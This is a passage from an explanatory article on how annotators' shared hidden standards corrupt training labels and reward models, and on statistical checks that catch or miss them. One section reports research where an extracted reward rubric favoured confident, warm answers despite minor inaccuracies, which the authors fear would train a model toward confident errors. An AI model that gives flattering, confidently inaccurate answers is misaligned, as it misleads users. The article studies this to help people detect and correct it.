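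Their dataset had 3,000 samples, each with one feature that could take five values and one of five labels. They varied, in eight steps, how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human annotator, producing 200 versions with kappa values from 0 to 1. In each case they trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted samples and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones.

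When the simulated annotator made random errors, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned these errors, so some of its apparent mistakes were mistakes in the test labels. The ordinary test score, which uses the corrupted labels, was therefore too low, as it is for the model trained on the careless annotator's labels.

Reidsma and Carletta then made the annotator overuse the least common label. The network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted many of the resulting errors as correct because the test labels had the same fault. Below a certain kappa, the ordinary score was higher than the true one. That turning point depended on how strongly the feature predicted the true label:

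| Link between feature and true label | Kappa below which the test score was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | Within the range that researchers considered tolerable |
| Weak | Could be above 0.8 |

An annotator who overuses one label is more like a lenient or severe marker than like the tone annotator, so the simulation doesn't show how high kappa must be to rule out substitution. But its scores were inflated, as in the running example, because the training and test labels contained the same errors. Reidsma and Carletta concluded that researchers should examine the form of disagreement as well as its amount.

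In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) considered where in a dataset the noise falls. They divided items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin whose bias can differ from other annotators' coins. They studied hard case bias, the share of easy items that a model gets wrong because of the hard items in its training data.

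The size of the bias depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm minimises the number of training errors, the worst-case bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of items. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, the bias can still be about 1%. But such an algorithm is impractical for large datasets. With the voted perceptron, which was popular in language processing at the time, the bias can stay constant however large the dataset is. The voted perceptron moves its dividing line whenever it gets a training item wrong, and moves it further for items far from the line. If the hard items all lie far out on one side, their random labels keep moving the line into the easy items.

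These are worst cases, and the result for the voted perceptron relies on a simplified model of how the algorithm behaves. Developers also do not build reward models with voted perceptrons. The result is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that even coin-flip errors can do lasting damage if they are concentrated on one kind of item.

Wu found a similar effect in modern reward models. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Every label in each group was swapped, so neither group had a correct majority to learn from. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns. Annotators' private standards may also matter most on close pairs, since a small preference for warmth can decide a comparison only if the answers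 are otherwise nearly equal.

A model may also learn one annotator's habits. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman cite a finding by Reidsma and op den Akker that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's other labels than with a different annotator's. They think this happened because the items annotators disagreed on shared features that the classifier could detect.

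In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran a larger test on three datasets of questions and sentence pairs, using BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art. Adding the identity of the annotator who wrote each example to the input raised the model's accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although the gain on one dataset could have been chance. The model could also often identify the most prolific annotators from the text alone.

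Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. To check whether those people had written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of the examples by each of the five most prolific annotators, one annotator at a time, into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that person's examples rose by 10–20 points in two of the datasets, which would be surprising if the examples were inherently difficult. In the third and largest dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

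The annotators in this study wrote the examples as well as labelling them, so the model could learn their turns of phrase. An annotator who only labels other people's text gives a model less to identify them by, so the 23-point drop is weak evidence of how far a model would copy such a person's standards. BERT is also far less capable than current models.

### Reading a rubric off a reward model

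If a reward model has absorbed annotators' standards, it should be possible to write those standards down. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a method for doing so called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), which they developed at OpenAI. ARGO searches for a written rubric that leads a language model, acting as a judge, to make the same choices as the reward model:

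$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{reward model}},\ p_{\text{judge}}\right)\right]$$

Each $p$ is the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many pairs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the reward model gives answer 1 an 80% chance, the divergence is 0 when the judge also gives it 80%, 0.19 when the judge gives it 50%, and 0.83 when the judge gives it 20%.

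The search uses reinforcement learning. In each round, a language model writes candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of answer pairs. ARGO scores each rubric by how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's, then trains the rubric-writing model to produce more rubrics like the high-scoring ones. It then rewrites the instructions for the next round based on a review of the latest attempts.

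Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on preferences from two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while population B consisted of experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The best rubrics looked quite different:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Main priorities | Relevance and usable content, such as code or lists | The exact answer requested, with few extras, and factual accuracy |
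| User's assumptions | Accept them | Ask one targeted question if something important is unclear |
| Tone | Warm, confident and affirming | Natural, without excessive validation |
| Uncertainty and refusals | Penalise excessive caution and refusing to guess | Penalise invented details and prefer short refusals |

Accuracy came fourth in population A's rubric, which described concrete content as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues worry that training on this reward would encourage a model to give confident answers with errors that users notice only on closer inspection.

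The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so the contrast between them does not isolate the difference in their standards. If population A asked for code and lists more often, a rubric that favours code and lists might partly reflect those requests. Sodhi and colleagues also do not say that population A was meant to apply OpenAI's policies, and its preferences were not errors if it was only asked which answers it liked.

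The extracted rubrics are only approximations. For population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy, while rubrics trained directly on the users' raw labels reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model gave a clearer signal because it had smoothed out noise in the labels. That smoothing would remove users' random errors but keep any preference they shared.

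They also extracted rubrics from reward models that compared webpages with the same content but different designs. The rubrics gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one comparison, the reward model preferred the page with the better layout even though some of its buttons were broken.

The people who supplied those labels may have done nothing wrong. The reward model was trained on comparisons of webpages' aesthetics, and a page with broken buttons can still look better. The labels followed the wrong standard only in the sense that developers want pages that both work and look good. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for functionality. Editing the extracted rubric might also help, but they do not yet know whether removing an unwanted criterion and training on the edited version would reliably change a model's behaviour.

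## Why do the usual quality checks miss it?

Extracting a rubric from a reward model can reveal that its labels followed the wrong standard, but by then the developer has already paid for the labels and trained on them. Most quality checks happen earlier. Klie and colleagues went through 591 publications that introduced text datasets and noted which checks each one reported. About half of the publications involved human annotators, with these results:

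| Check | Share of publications reporting it |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between annotators | 52% |
| Having someone validate the labels | 41% |
| Taking a majority vote | 34% |
| Estimating the error rate | 18% |
| Giving annotators a qualification test | 18% |
| Mixing in gold items | 9% |
| Combining labels with a statistical model of the annotators | 1% |

The figures for majority votes and statistical models are percentages of the publications where combining labels was relevant. Actual use may be higher, since 46% of those publications did not clearly explain how they combined labels. The sample consists of research datasets and ends in 2022, so AI companies' private projects may work differently.

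Several of these checks compare labels with other labels instead of with the rubric. They usually catch the careless annotator in the running example, because other annotators rarely repeat the same random errors, but they often miss the tone annotator if colleagues share the same standard.

### Agreement

Suppose pairs of annotators from the running example label all 1,000 answers. Each annotator passes about half of them, so two annotators would agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

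| Pair of annotators | Agreement | Kappa | Share of their labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and tone | 90% | 0.80 | 5% |
| Faithful and careless | 90% | 0.80 | 5% |
| Careless and careless | 82% | 0.64 | 10% |
| Tone and tone | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

A manager who required a kappa of 0.8 would approve the two tone annotators and retrain the two careless ones, even though both pairs mislabel 10% of the answers and the careless pair's labels are better training data.

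Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, sum up the problem as "two wrongs make a right". In their example, a dataset of names that one of them helped to collect, annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names, and each shared oversight counted as agreement.

Poor working conditions can have the same effect. In *Counting on Consensus*, James (2026) warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons. If two careless annotators run short of time and start judging by tone, their kappa rises from 0.64 to 1.00. James also notes that agreement can be high because the guidelines are biased or too simple.

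A single agreement score for a whole dataset can hide serious disagreement about part of it. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a project in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.786 overall, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8. It was 0.794 for replies that answered the question directly, but only 0.097, barely better than chance, for evasive replies, which were about half of the data.

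Artstein explains the high overall figure with an analogy. Two people who can't tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, will still agree closely on the weights of a mixed group, because both know elephants are heavier than mice. Similarly, the annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones, but could not reliably rank the evasive ones against each other.

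The faithful and tone annotators are a more extreme case. Their kappa is 1 on the 900 answers where accuracy and warmth go together and −1 on the 100 conflict items, which they always label differently. Measuring agreement on the conflict items alone would expose the problem, but the manager would first have to suspect that tone was influencing the labels.

Some projects delete items that annotators disagree on, as 9% of the publications in Klie and colleagues' sample reported doing. If the faithful and tone annotators label the same answers, this removes exactly the 100 conflict items. The remaining 900 labels are all correct, but every accurate answer among them is warm and every inaccurate one is cold. A model trained on them could learn to grade by either accuracy or warmth, since both fit all 900 labels.

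### Majority votes and second opinions

Majority voting corrects most random errors. If three careless annotators each mislabel a random 10% of answers, all three are wrong on the same answer 0.1% of the time and exactly two are wrong 2.7% of the time, so the majority is wrong on 2.8% of answers. With five careless annotators, the figure falls to 0.9%. Tone annotators all mislabel the same answers, so the majority is still wrong on 10% of answers, however many of them vote.

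In mixed teams, the errors move towards the conflict items:

| Team | Expected errors in 1,000 majority labels | Errors on the 100 conflict items |
|---|---|---|
| Three careless | 28 | About 3 |
| Two careless, one tone | 28 | 19 |
| One careless, two tone | 100 | 100 |
| Three tone | 100 | 100 |

Replacing one careless annotator with a tone annotator does not change the overall error rate, but most of the errors now follow a pattern that a model could learn.

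Projects also score annotators by how often they depart from the majority label, a practice Klie and colleagues describe. On a team with one faithful annotator and two tone annotators, the faithful one departs from the majority 100 times and the others never do. A manager who removed annotators on this basis would dismiss the only person following the rubric.

Asking one reviewer after another to check a label has a similar weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give an example in which an annotator prefers the longer of two answers even though it is worse. Two reviewers who also like long answers approve the label in turn. A system that treats these approvals as independent evidence assigns the wrong label more confidence with each one and accepts it.

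In the running example, suppose a system starts with even odds that an answer is accurate and assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, independently of one another. Each approval then multiplies the odds by nine, so the system's confidence rises to 90% after one approval, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three. But if every reviewer judges by tone, the first approval shows only that the answer is warm. A warm answer has a 90% chance of being accurate, however many more reviewers approve it. Yang and colleagues prove that a system of this kind can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when reviewers share a persistent bias.

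Their own system tracks two explanations for repeated approval, that the label is right and that the reviewers share a bias. It can then request a fresh label or an arbitrator instead of another review. In tests where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that estimated correctness and bias separately. But the designers have to specify the possible biases and their effects in advance, so the system suits a known bias better than an unsuspected one.

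### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that weights them by reliability, even when nobody knows the true labels. They developed it for patient records, where different doctors may record different answers from the same patient. A common way to run it is as follows:

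1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each item's true label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses to estimate their error rate for each class of item.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each possible true label is.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through the third step for an item that two annotators place in category 1 and a third in category 2. Category 1 contains 20% of all items. If the item belongs there, the three annotators would give these labels with probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.10. If it belongs in category 2, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.80. Multiplying each set by the size of the category gives:

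$$\text{category 1: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.10 = 0.00975$$

$$\text{category 2: } 0.8 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 = 0.0768$$

The second product is about eight times the first, so the item has an 89% chance of belonging in category 2, even though two of the three annotators chose category 1.

The Dawid–Skene model can be much more accurate than majority voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) includes a simulation in which annotators missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three annotators per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels, while the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.1%.

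If the team has one faithful annotator and two tone annotators, the majority label is always the tone annotators' label. The second step therefore rates the tone annotators as 100% accurate and the faithful annotator as 90% accurate. The third step gives the tone annotators even more weight, and repeating the steps never corrects the estimates.

This happens because the model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Two annotators who each made independent errors on 10% of the answers would make the same error on about ten answers in 1,000. Under that assumption, 100 identical errors would be almost impossible, so the model assigns a much higher probability to the two being right and the third having made 100 errors alone. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) calls the approach "a popularity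 contest for labels".

Newer methods drop the independence assumption. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators where the standard approach almost always picks the wrong label, even when given each annotator's correct error rate. Their alternative also models which annotators tend to vote together, so it can discount redundant agreement. With six language models as annotators, it outperformed the older methods on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

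Comparing annotators with each other can't help if they all share the same wrong standard. Three annotators who all judge by tone instead of the rubric can agree as closely as three who follow it, so their labels look equally reliable. Decomposing the variance has the same limitation.

The Dawid–Skene model has another limitation, which would remain even if it were given the target labels. It describes each annotator by one set of error rates for each class. The tone annotator and the careless annotator both have an error rate of about 10% for each class, so the model describes them identically. It can't represent that the tone annotator always labels accurate answers correctly when they are warm and incorrectly when they are cold.

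Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, show that this can make the model worse than a majority vote. In their example, about 100 in every 10,000 items are of a rare type, and the rest are of a common type. Half of the annotators are 80% accurate on the common type and guess on the rare one, and the other half do the reverse. The model learns mostly from the common items, so it estimates that the first group is more reliable and gives most weight to their guesses about the rare items.

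Majority voting does well in this example because the guesses cancel out. It would fail if the first group judged the rare items by a shared standard that gave the wrong label. That group's half of the votes would then all be wrong, as would a fifth of the other half, so the wrong label would win with about 60% of the votes.

### Letting a model look for errors

Automatic error detection can work with only one label per item, because it compares each label with a model's prediction. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes confident learning as one of the most prominent techniques. Confident learning first trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest, then repeats this with different parts until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

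Confident learning then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class for items labeled with it. An item counts as a likely error if its probability for a different class exceeds that class's threshold. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. One version then flags that many items in each class, starting with those whose labels the model gives the lowest probability.

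This works perfectly on the careless annotator's labels. A well-trained model gives accurate answers a 90% chance of passing and inaccurate ones a 10% chance. About 450 of the answers labelled "pass" are accurate and 50 are not, so their average probability of passing, which is the threshold, is 82%. Every accurate answer scores above that, so confident learning flags the 50 or so that the annotator labelled "fail". It finds the wrong passes in the same way.

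A model trained on the tone annotator's labels reproduces them all, including the 100 wrong ones, so there is nothing to flag.

Real datasets often mix standards. Suppose each answer gets a single label, and tone annotators supply 20% of the labels while faithful annotators supply the rest. Twenty of the 100 conflict items then have the wrong label. The model gives each of those labels a probability of 20%, so a reviewer who ranks all the labels from least to most probable will see them first.

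Confident learning would still miss them, because the model is only 80% sure of the right label, below the threshold of about 97%. The technique assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's class (*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets*, 2026). Chew and colleagues observe that methods for handling label noise often make this assumption, or treat errors as completely random, because researchers understand little about how real annotation errors arise.

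If tone annotators supply 60% of the labels, ranking by probability also fails, because the 40 correct labels on conflict items look less probable than the 60 wrong ones. A tool that automatically reversed the most suspicious labels would reverse those 40 and increase the number of errors from 60 to 100.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested how well models find errors that people really make. In one of their datasets, experts had labelled the part of speech of each word in a set of tweets. Crowdworkers later labelled the same words, and for about 20% of the words, a majority of them disagreed with the experts. Chong and colleagues treated the experts' labels as true and the crowd's as a source of realistic errors. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, on several versions of the data.

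When the errors were artificial, either random or dependent only on the class, the model's true accuracy stayed high. It gave the wrong labels distinctively low probabilities, which made them easy to find. Human errors were harder to separate from correct labels. As their share grew on the more challenging versions, accuracy measured against the faulty labels appeared to rise while true accuracy fell.

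Chong and colleagues then used an ensemble of models to find and correct suspicious labels in the data for selecting and testing models, leaving the training labels as they were:

| Source of errors | Measured accuracy before correction | Measured accuracy after correction | True accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers (5% of labels) | 89.3% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| The crowd's majority (about 20% of labels) | 89.3% | 88.5% | 82.0% |

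Correction made the test almost exact when the errors came from individual crowdworkers, but the test still overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when they came from the majority. The ensemble found some of the majority's errors but missed too many to make the test reliable. Among the labels it ranked as most suspicious, 48% were wrong, compared with about 20% in the whole dataset.

The crowdworkers may have known less grammar than the experts rather than preferring another standard, so the experiment concerns shared errors in general. Its models are also old. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) provides more recent evidence from an audit of a large collection of scanned documents. Reviewers found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the 40,000 test pages, while confident learning, run with eleven different models, estimated error rates of only 2.0% to 6.0%. Depending on the model, it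 flagged between 10.5% and 22.8% of the faulty labels, and roughly half of its flags were on labels that the reviewers accepted. Some of the missed errors may have been one-off mistakes on unusual pages, so the result doesn't separate out the effect of shared standards, but it shows that a dataset can have many more errors than confident learning estimates.

### Gold items, inspections and written reasons

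Gold items let a project compare an annotator's labels directly with the rubric, because their target labels are already known. Klie and colleagues report that experts often assign these labels in advance. Suppose a test uses 20 gold items drawn at random from the running example. The tone annotator and the careless annotator each get two wrong on average, and each has a 12% chance of a perfect score. The test is equally likely to catch either, but its score does not distinguish between them.

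An annotator who fails the test may lose work, so managers have a good reason to use only gold items that seem clear or that several experts label alike. Conflict items are likely to drop out, since people with different standards label them differently. If none remain, the tone annotator scores 100% and the careless annotator about 90%, so the wrong person does better on the test. This is an argument from incentives, and it is unclear how often it happens. A project can avoid the problem by including conflict items on purpose.

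Inspecting finished labels against the rubric is more promising. Among 200 random labels by the tone annotator, about 20 would be wrong. An inspector who looked at those 20 together might notice that every answer was either accurate but cold or inaccurate but warm, a pattern that an error rate alone would not reveal.

Inspectors can also share the annotators' mistakes. Klie and colleagues report that crowdworkers validated a quarter of the labels in TACRED, a relation extraction dataset. Its creators then inspected 300 examples themselves and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later team inspected the whole dataset and found errors in 23.9%. A random sample of 300 would rarely miss the true rate by more than five points, so the two teams probably disagreed about what counted as an error.

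Some projects ask annotators to justify their labels in writing. This can catch an annotator who doesn't know that tone is irrelevant and writes that an answer sounds cold. It is less useful when the annotator knows which reasons the rubric allows. Someone who dislikes a curt answer about paracetamol can look for a questionable medical detail and cite that instead. Lumley's Rater 3 did something similar when she thought a text was too short but took the mark off for spelling. A reviewer who reads only the justification sees a valid criterion and may not realise that the annotator chose it after deciding on the label.

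### Only one label per item

Many datasets have too few repeated labels for agreement checks. Artstein, like Passonneau and Carpenter, describes a standard practice in which several annotators label a sample and, once their agreement is high enough, a single annotator labels each remaining item. Passonneau and Carpenter add that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether the sample represents the rest of the data. A random sample of 50 answers from the running example would contain only about five conflict items.

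Outside the sample, each answer has only one label, so a manager can't check for agreement, take a vote or use the Dawid–Skene model to estimate reliability. The manager can still compare annotators' pass rates, which might reveal someone who is unusually lenient or strict. But this would miss the tone annotator, who passes half of the answers, just as the faithful annotator does.

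## How can it be detected?

A manager can catch the tone annotator by comparing their labels with an outside standard instead of with colleagues' labels. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes two ways testing researchers judge raters. With an internal frame of reference, they check how closely a rater's scores match other raters' scores, and with an external one, they check the scores against an outside standard, usually scores that a group of experts has agreed on. The frame of reference largely determines whether a method can find a departure from the rubric that the whole team shares.

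### Gold items on which standards conflict

Gold items are an external check. Randomly chosen ones don't separate the tone annotator from the careless one, but conflict items do:

| Test | Faithful annotator | Tone annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random gold items | 50 correct | 45 expected | 45 expected |
| 20 conflict items | 20 correct | 0 correct | 18 expected |

Even five conflict items would nearly be enough to tell the two annotators apart. The tone annotator would get none right, while the careless annotator would get at least three right more than 99% of the time.

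Annotators who only sometimes judge by tone are harder to catch. Suppose an annotator judges by tone on 30% of conflict items and follows the rubric on the rest. Their expected score on 20 conflict items is 14. A manager who investigated every score of 15 or below would catch this annotator 76% of the time and also flag the careless annotator 4% of the time.

The tone annotator scores zero on conflict items but mislabels only 10% of the dataset, so a score on these items is not an overall error rate. The test should also include ordinary items of similar difficulty. An annotator who does equally badly on both kinds probably finds the task hard, while one who fails only the conflict items is probably following another standard.

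The manager does not know in advance that tone is the problem, so they have to guess which standards annotators might hold. They can list qualities that people notice easily but the rubric ignores, such as length, layout, confidence, spelling and agreement with the user, and look for items where judging by each quality would give the wrong label. *RubricBench* (2026) is a ready-made collection of such items. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, selected partly for misleading surface features, and each pair has an expert-written rubric.

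Managers can also create conflict items by editing answers. If they rewrite a warm, accurate answer coldly without changing any facts, its target label stays the same. An annotator who repeatedly passes the warm versions and fails the cold ones is responding to tone. *JudgmentBench* used a similar method, reversing which of two answers was longer.

Neither approach finds a standard that nobody thought of. A pilot may find one if people with varied backgrounds label the same sample and someone then works out which label the rubric requires wherever their labels differ. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators without specialist knowledge applied a rubric and then met its creator to compare labels and notes. The annotators' own interpretations turned out to have shaped how they applied the criteria.

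Before gold items are used, someone who has read only the rubric should check their target labels. In the same project, when a criterion was hard to apply, the rubric's designers often relied on their memories of what community members had said in workshops, including visual details that the written criteria left out. If designers label gold items this way, the test will penalise annotators for filling gaps in the rubric, because annotators who have only the text cannot know those details.

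A bad rubric can also make good annotators look inaccurate. Two experienced annotators judged 100 misleading pairs from *RubricBench* and were right 92% of the time with expert rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics a model had written.

An annotator may fail a conflict item because they misread the rubric or because they substituted their own standard. To tell which, a manager can explain the relevant rule and then test the annotator on new conflict items. Mixing these items into ordinary work prevents an annotator who disagrees with the rule from following it only when they recognise a test.

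### Repeat items

Giving annotators some of the same items again shows how stable their labels are. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reported such a check. Two of those papers varied the time between repeats, and both found that annotators became less consistent as it grew. Annotators who see an item twice in one session may therefore be relying more on memory than on judgement.

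Abercrombie and colleagues propose reading stability and agreement together:

| | Annotators disagree with each other | Annotators agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| **Each annotator is stable** | Differing perspectives on a subjective item | Straightforward item, good labels |
| **Each annotator is unstable** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labels | Systematic errors, or a change in values over time |

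On conflict items, the labels of a faithful annotator and a tone annotator fall in the top left cell of the matrix, which correctly suggests that the two hold different standards. But the labels of two tone annotators fall in the top right, which is the cell for good labelling, even though both annotators depart from the rubric in the same way. The "systematic errors" in the bottom right are unusual events such as mass spamming, not the systematic noise a tone annotator produces.

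Abercrombie and colleagues tested the matrix on four tasks, including judging whether text was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. For each task, they took 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed and had crowdworkers label them twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people finished. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and individual annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time.

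Different people disagreed on 33.3% of labels, while the same person labeling an item twice disagreed with themselves on 25.8%, about three-quarters as much. A disputed item therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators followed different standards. The three-quarters figure could be quite different for less contentious items.

The experiment did not confirm the matrix's interpretations. Two researchers classified the items as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous, but they struggled to agree, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Their final classifications had no significant relationship with agreement or stability.

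The gap between stability (how often annotators repeat their own labels) and agreement (how often they match each other) is easier to interpret than the cells. Two careless annotators agree with each other exactly as often as with their own earlier labels, so the gap is zero and there is no sign of differing standards. The faithful and tone annotators repeat all of their own labels but agree with each other on 90% of answers, and this ten-point gap comes entirely from a stable difference between them.

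### Patterns in disputed items

Reidsma and Carletta suggest a test that needs only two annotators' labels for the same items. The analyst removes every item the two agree on, then tests whether their labels on the remaining items are related. In the paper's example, one annotator tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both correctly, so the same combination of labels keeps recurring among their disagreements.

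Suppose two annotators grade answers as good, fair or poor and disagree on 60 of them. If the errors are random and the three grades are equally common, each of the six possible pairs of differing grades (counting who gave which) should occur about ten times. If the second annotator marks cold answers down by one grade, and this causes all the disagreements, the first annotator will have chosen good and the second fair, or the first fair and the second poor, in all 60 cases.

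Patternless disagreements show a statistical relationship between the annotators' labels, because two labels on a disputed item can never match. This corrects Reidsma and Carletta, who say that such disagreements should show no relationship at all. The analyst therefore has to compare the disputed labels with what chance would produce when matches are impossible. This test is useless with pass/fail labels, because one annotator's label on a disputed item always determines the other's.

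For pass/fail labels, an analyst can instead compare how often annotators disagree on each kind of item. In the running example, the faithful and careless annotators disagree on about 10% of each kind, while the faithful and tone annotators disagree only on the conflict items.

Looking only at the disputed answers would be misleading here. The careless annotator passes about 50 answers that the faithful annotator fails. About 45 of those are cold because most inaccurate answers in the dataset are cold, not because the careless annotator prefers coldness.

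Reidsma and Carletta accept that their test can miss patterns, for example when too few items have labels from both annotators. For complicated cases, they suggest simulating the suspected kind and amount of disagreement to see how it would affect a trained model. When two annotators share a standard, there are no disagreements between them to test.

### A regression for each annotator

Cai used regression to estimate raters' weights from imaginary test-takers. A project can do the same with real labels and compare the weights with the rubric's:

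1. Have other people score a sample of items on each of the rubric's criteria, and on qualities outside the rubric that might influence annotators.
2. Collect the annotator's ordinary labels for the same items.
3. Use regression to estimate how much each score contributes to the annotator's labels.
4. Compare those weights with the ones the rubric prescribes.

With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, a linear regression on the running example gives these weights:

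| Annotator | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | 0 | 1 |
| Careless | About 0.8 | About 0 |

Random errors reduce the weight a careless annotator appears to give accuracy, without shifting that weight to warmth. The method compares annotators with the rubric, so it also works when every annotator judges by tone.

The criterion scores must come from someone other than the annotator, who may adjust them to fit an overall impression, as Lumley's Rater 3 did. The regression must also include every important criterion. If it includes warmth but not accuracy, the faithful annotator appears to give warmth a weight of 0.8, because 90% of warm answers are accurate and only 10% of cold ones are.

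Even with both criteria included, it is hard to separate qualities that usually go together. In the running example, accuracy and warmth have a correlation of 0.8, so the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many labels to estimate their weights as precisely as if the two were uncorrelated. Adding more conflict items to the sample reduces the number needed.

Many annotators label too few items for a separate regression. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, handle this by assuming that annotators' weights for a feature vary around a shared average. They applied this method to Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, and found that annotators differed most over whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. These were differences in taste rather than errors,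 but the same method could show which members of a labelling team give weight to something their rubric excludes.

Showing annotators their estimated weights could help explain those weights. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a system that tells people in plain language what it has inferred from their choices and lets them confirm or correct it. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these corrections improved predictions of the same people's other choices.

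An annotator told that they seem to fail answers that sound cold might realise that they had misread the rubric, or might defend the practice. An annotator who could lose work by admitting this may deny it, whereas people choosing films have little reason to hide their tastes.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Testing researchers often use a related method, the many-facet Rasch model, when several raters score each piece of work on several criteria. Wind (2012), in *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment*, gives the basic formula:

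$$\ln\frac{P_{nijx}}{P_{nij(x-1)}} = \theta_n - \lambda_i - \delta_j - \tau_x$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that annotator $i$ gives item $n$ a score of $x$ on criterion $j$ instead of the score just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the item, $\lambda_i$ the annotator's severity, $\delta_j$ the difficulty of the criterion and $\tau_x$ the difficulty of reaching that score from the one below. If an item's quality is 1, the annotator's severity is 0.5 and the other terms are 0, the annotator is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, times as likely to give the higher score as the lower one.

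This version assumes that an annotator is equally severe on every criterion. To drop that assumption, the analyst subtracts another term, $\varphi_{ij}$, for the annotator's extra severity on a particular criterion. If an annotator is one unit harsher on grammar than they are in general, the log-odds in the example fall from 0.5 to −0.5, and the lower score becomes more likely. Eckes lists this pattern, harshness on some criteria and leniency on others, among the well-documented rater effects.

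The method needs a separate score for each criterion and enough shared items to compare annotators. It can still miss an annotator who scores the wrong quality under a criterion's name. Suppose the tone annotator has to score accuracy separately and gives high marks to warm answers and low marks to cold ones. If half the answers are warm, the annotator's average accuracy score is normal and $\varphi_{ij}$ is close to zero. An analyst who suspects tone can estimate the annotator's severity separately for warm and cold answers, which would show extreme leniency on the warm answers and extreme severity on the cold ones.

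An analyst with no particular suspicion can check how well each annotator's scores fit the model, since someone who judges by an unusual standard will give many scores that differ from the model's predictions. Wind tested how informative such checks are, using 365 essays from a high school writing test in Georgia that 20 working raters and a committee of experts had scored. Measures of fit and agreement gave information about the raters comparable to that from direct measures of their accuracy against the experts.

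That is useful for projects without target labels, but it probably depends on most raters being close to the experts' standard. As in the variance decomposition, the effect of a standard that every annotator shares would be mistaken for a real difference between answers. To find a shared departure from the experts' standard, analysts can replace each score with a measure of how well it matches the experts' score.

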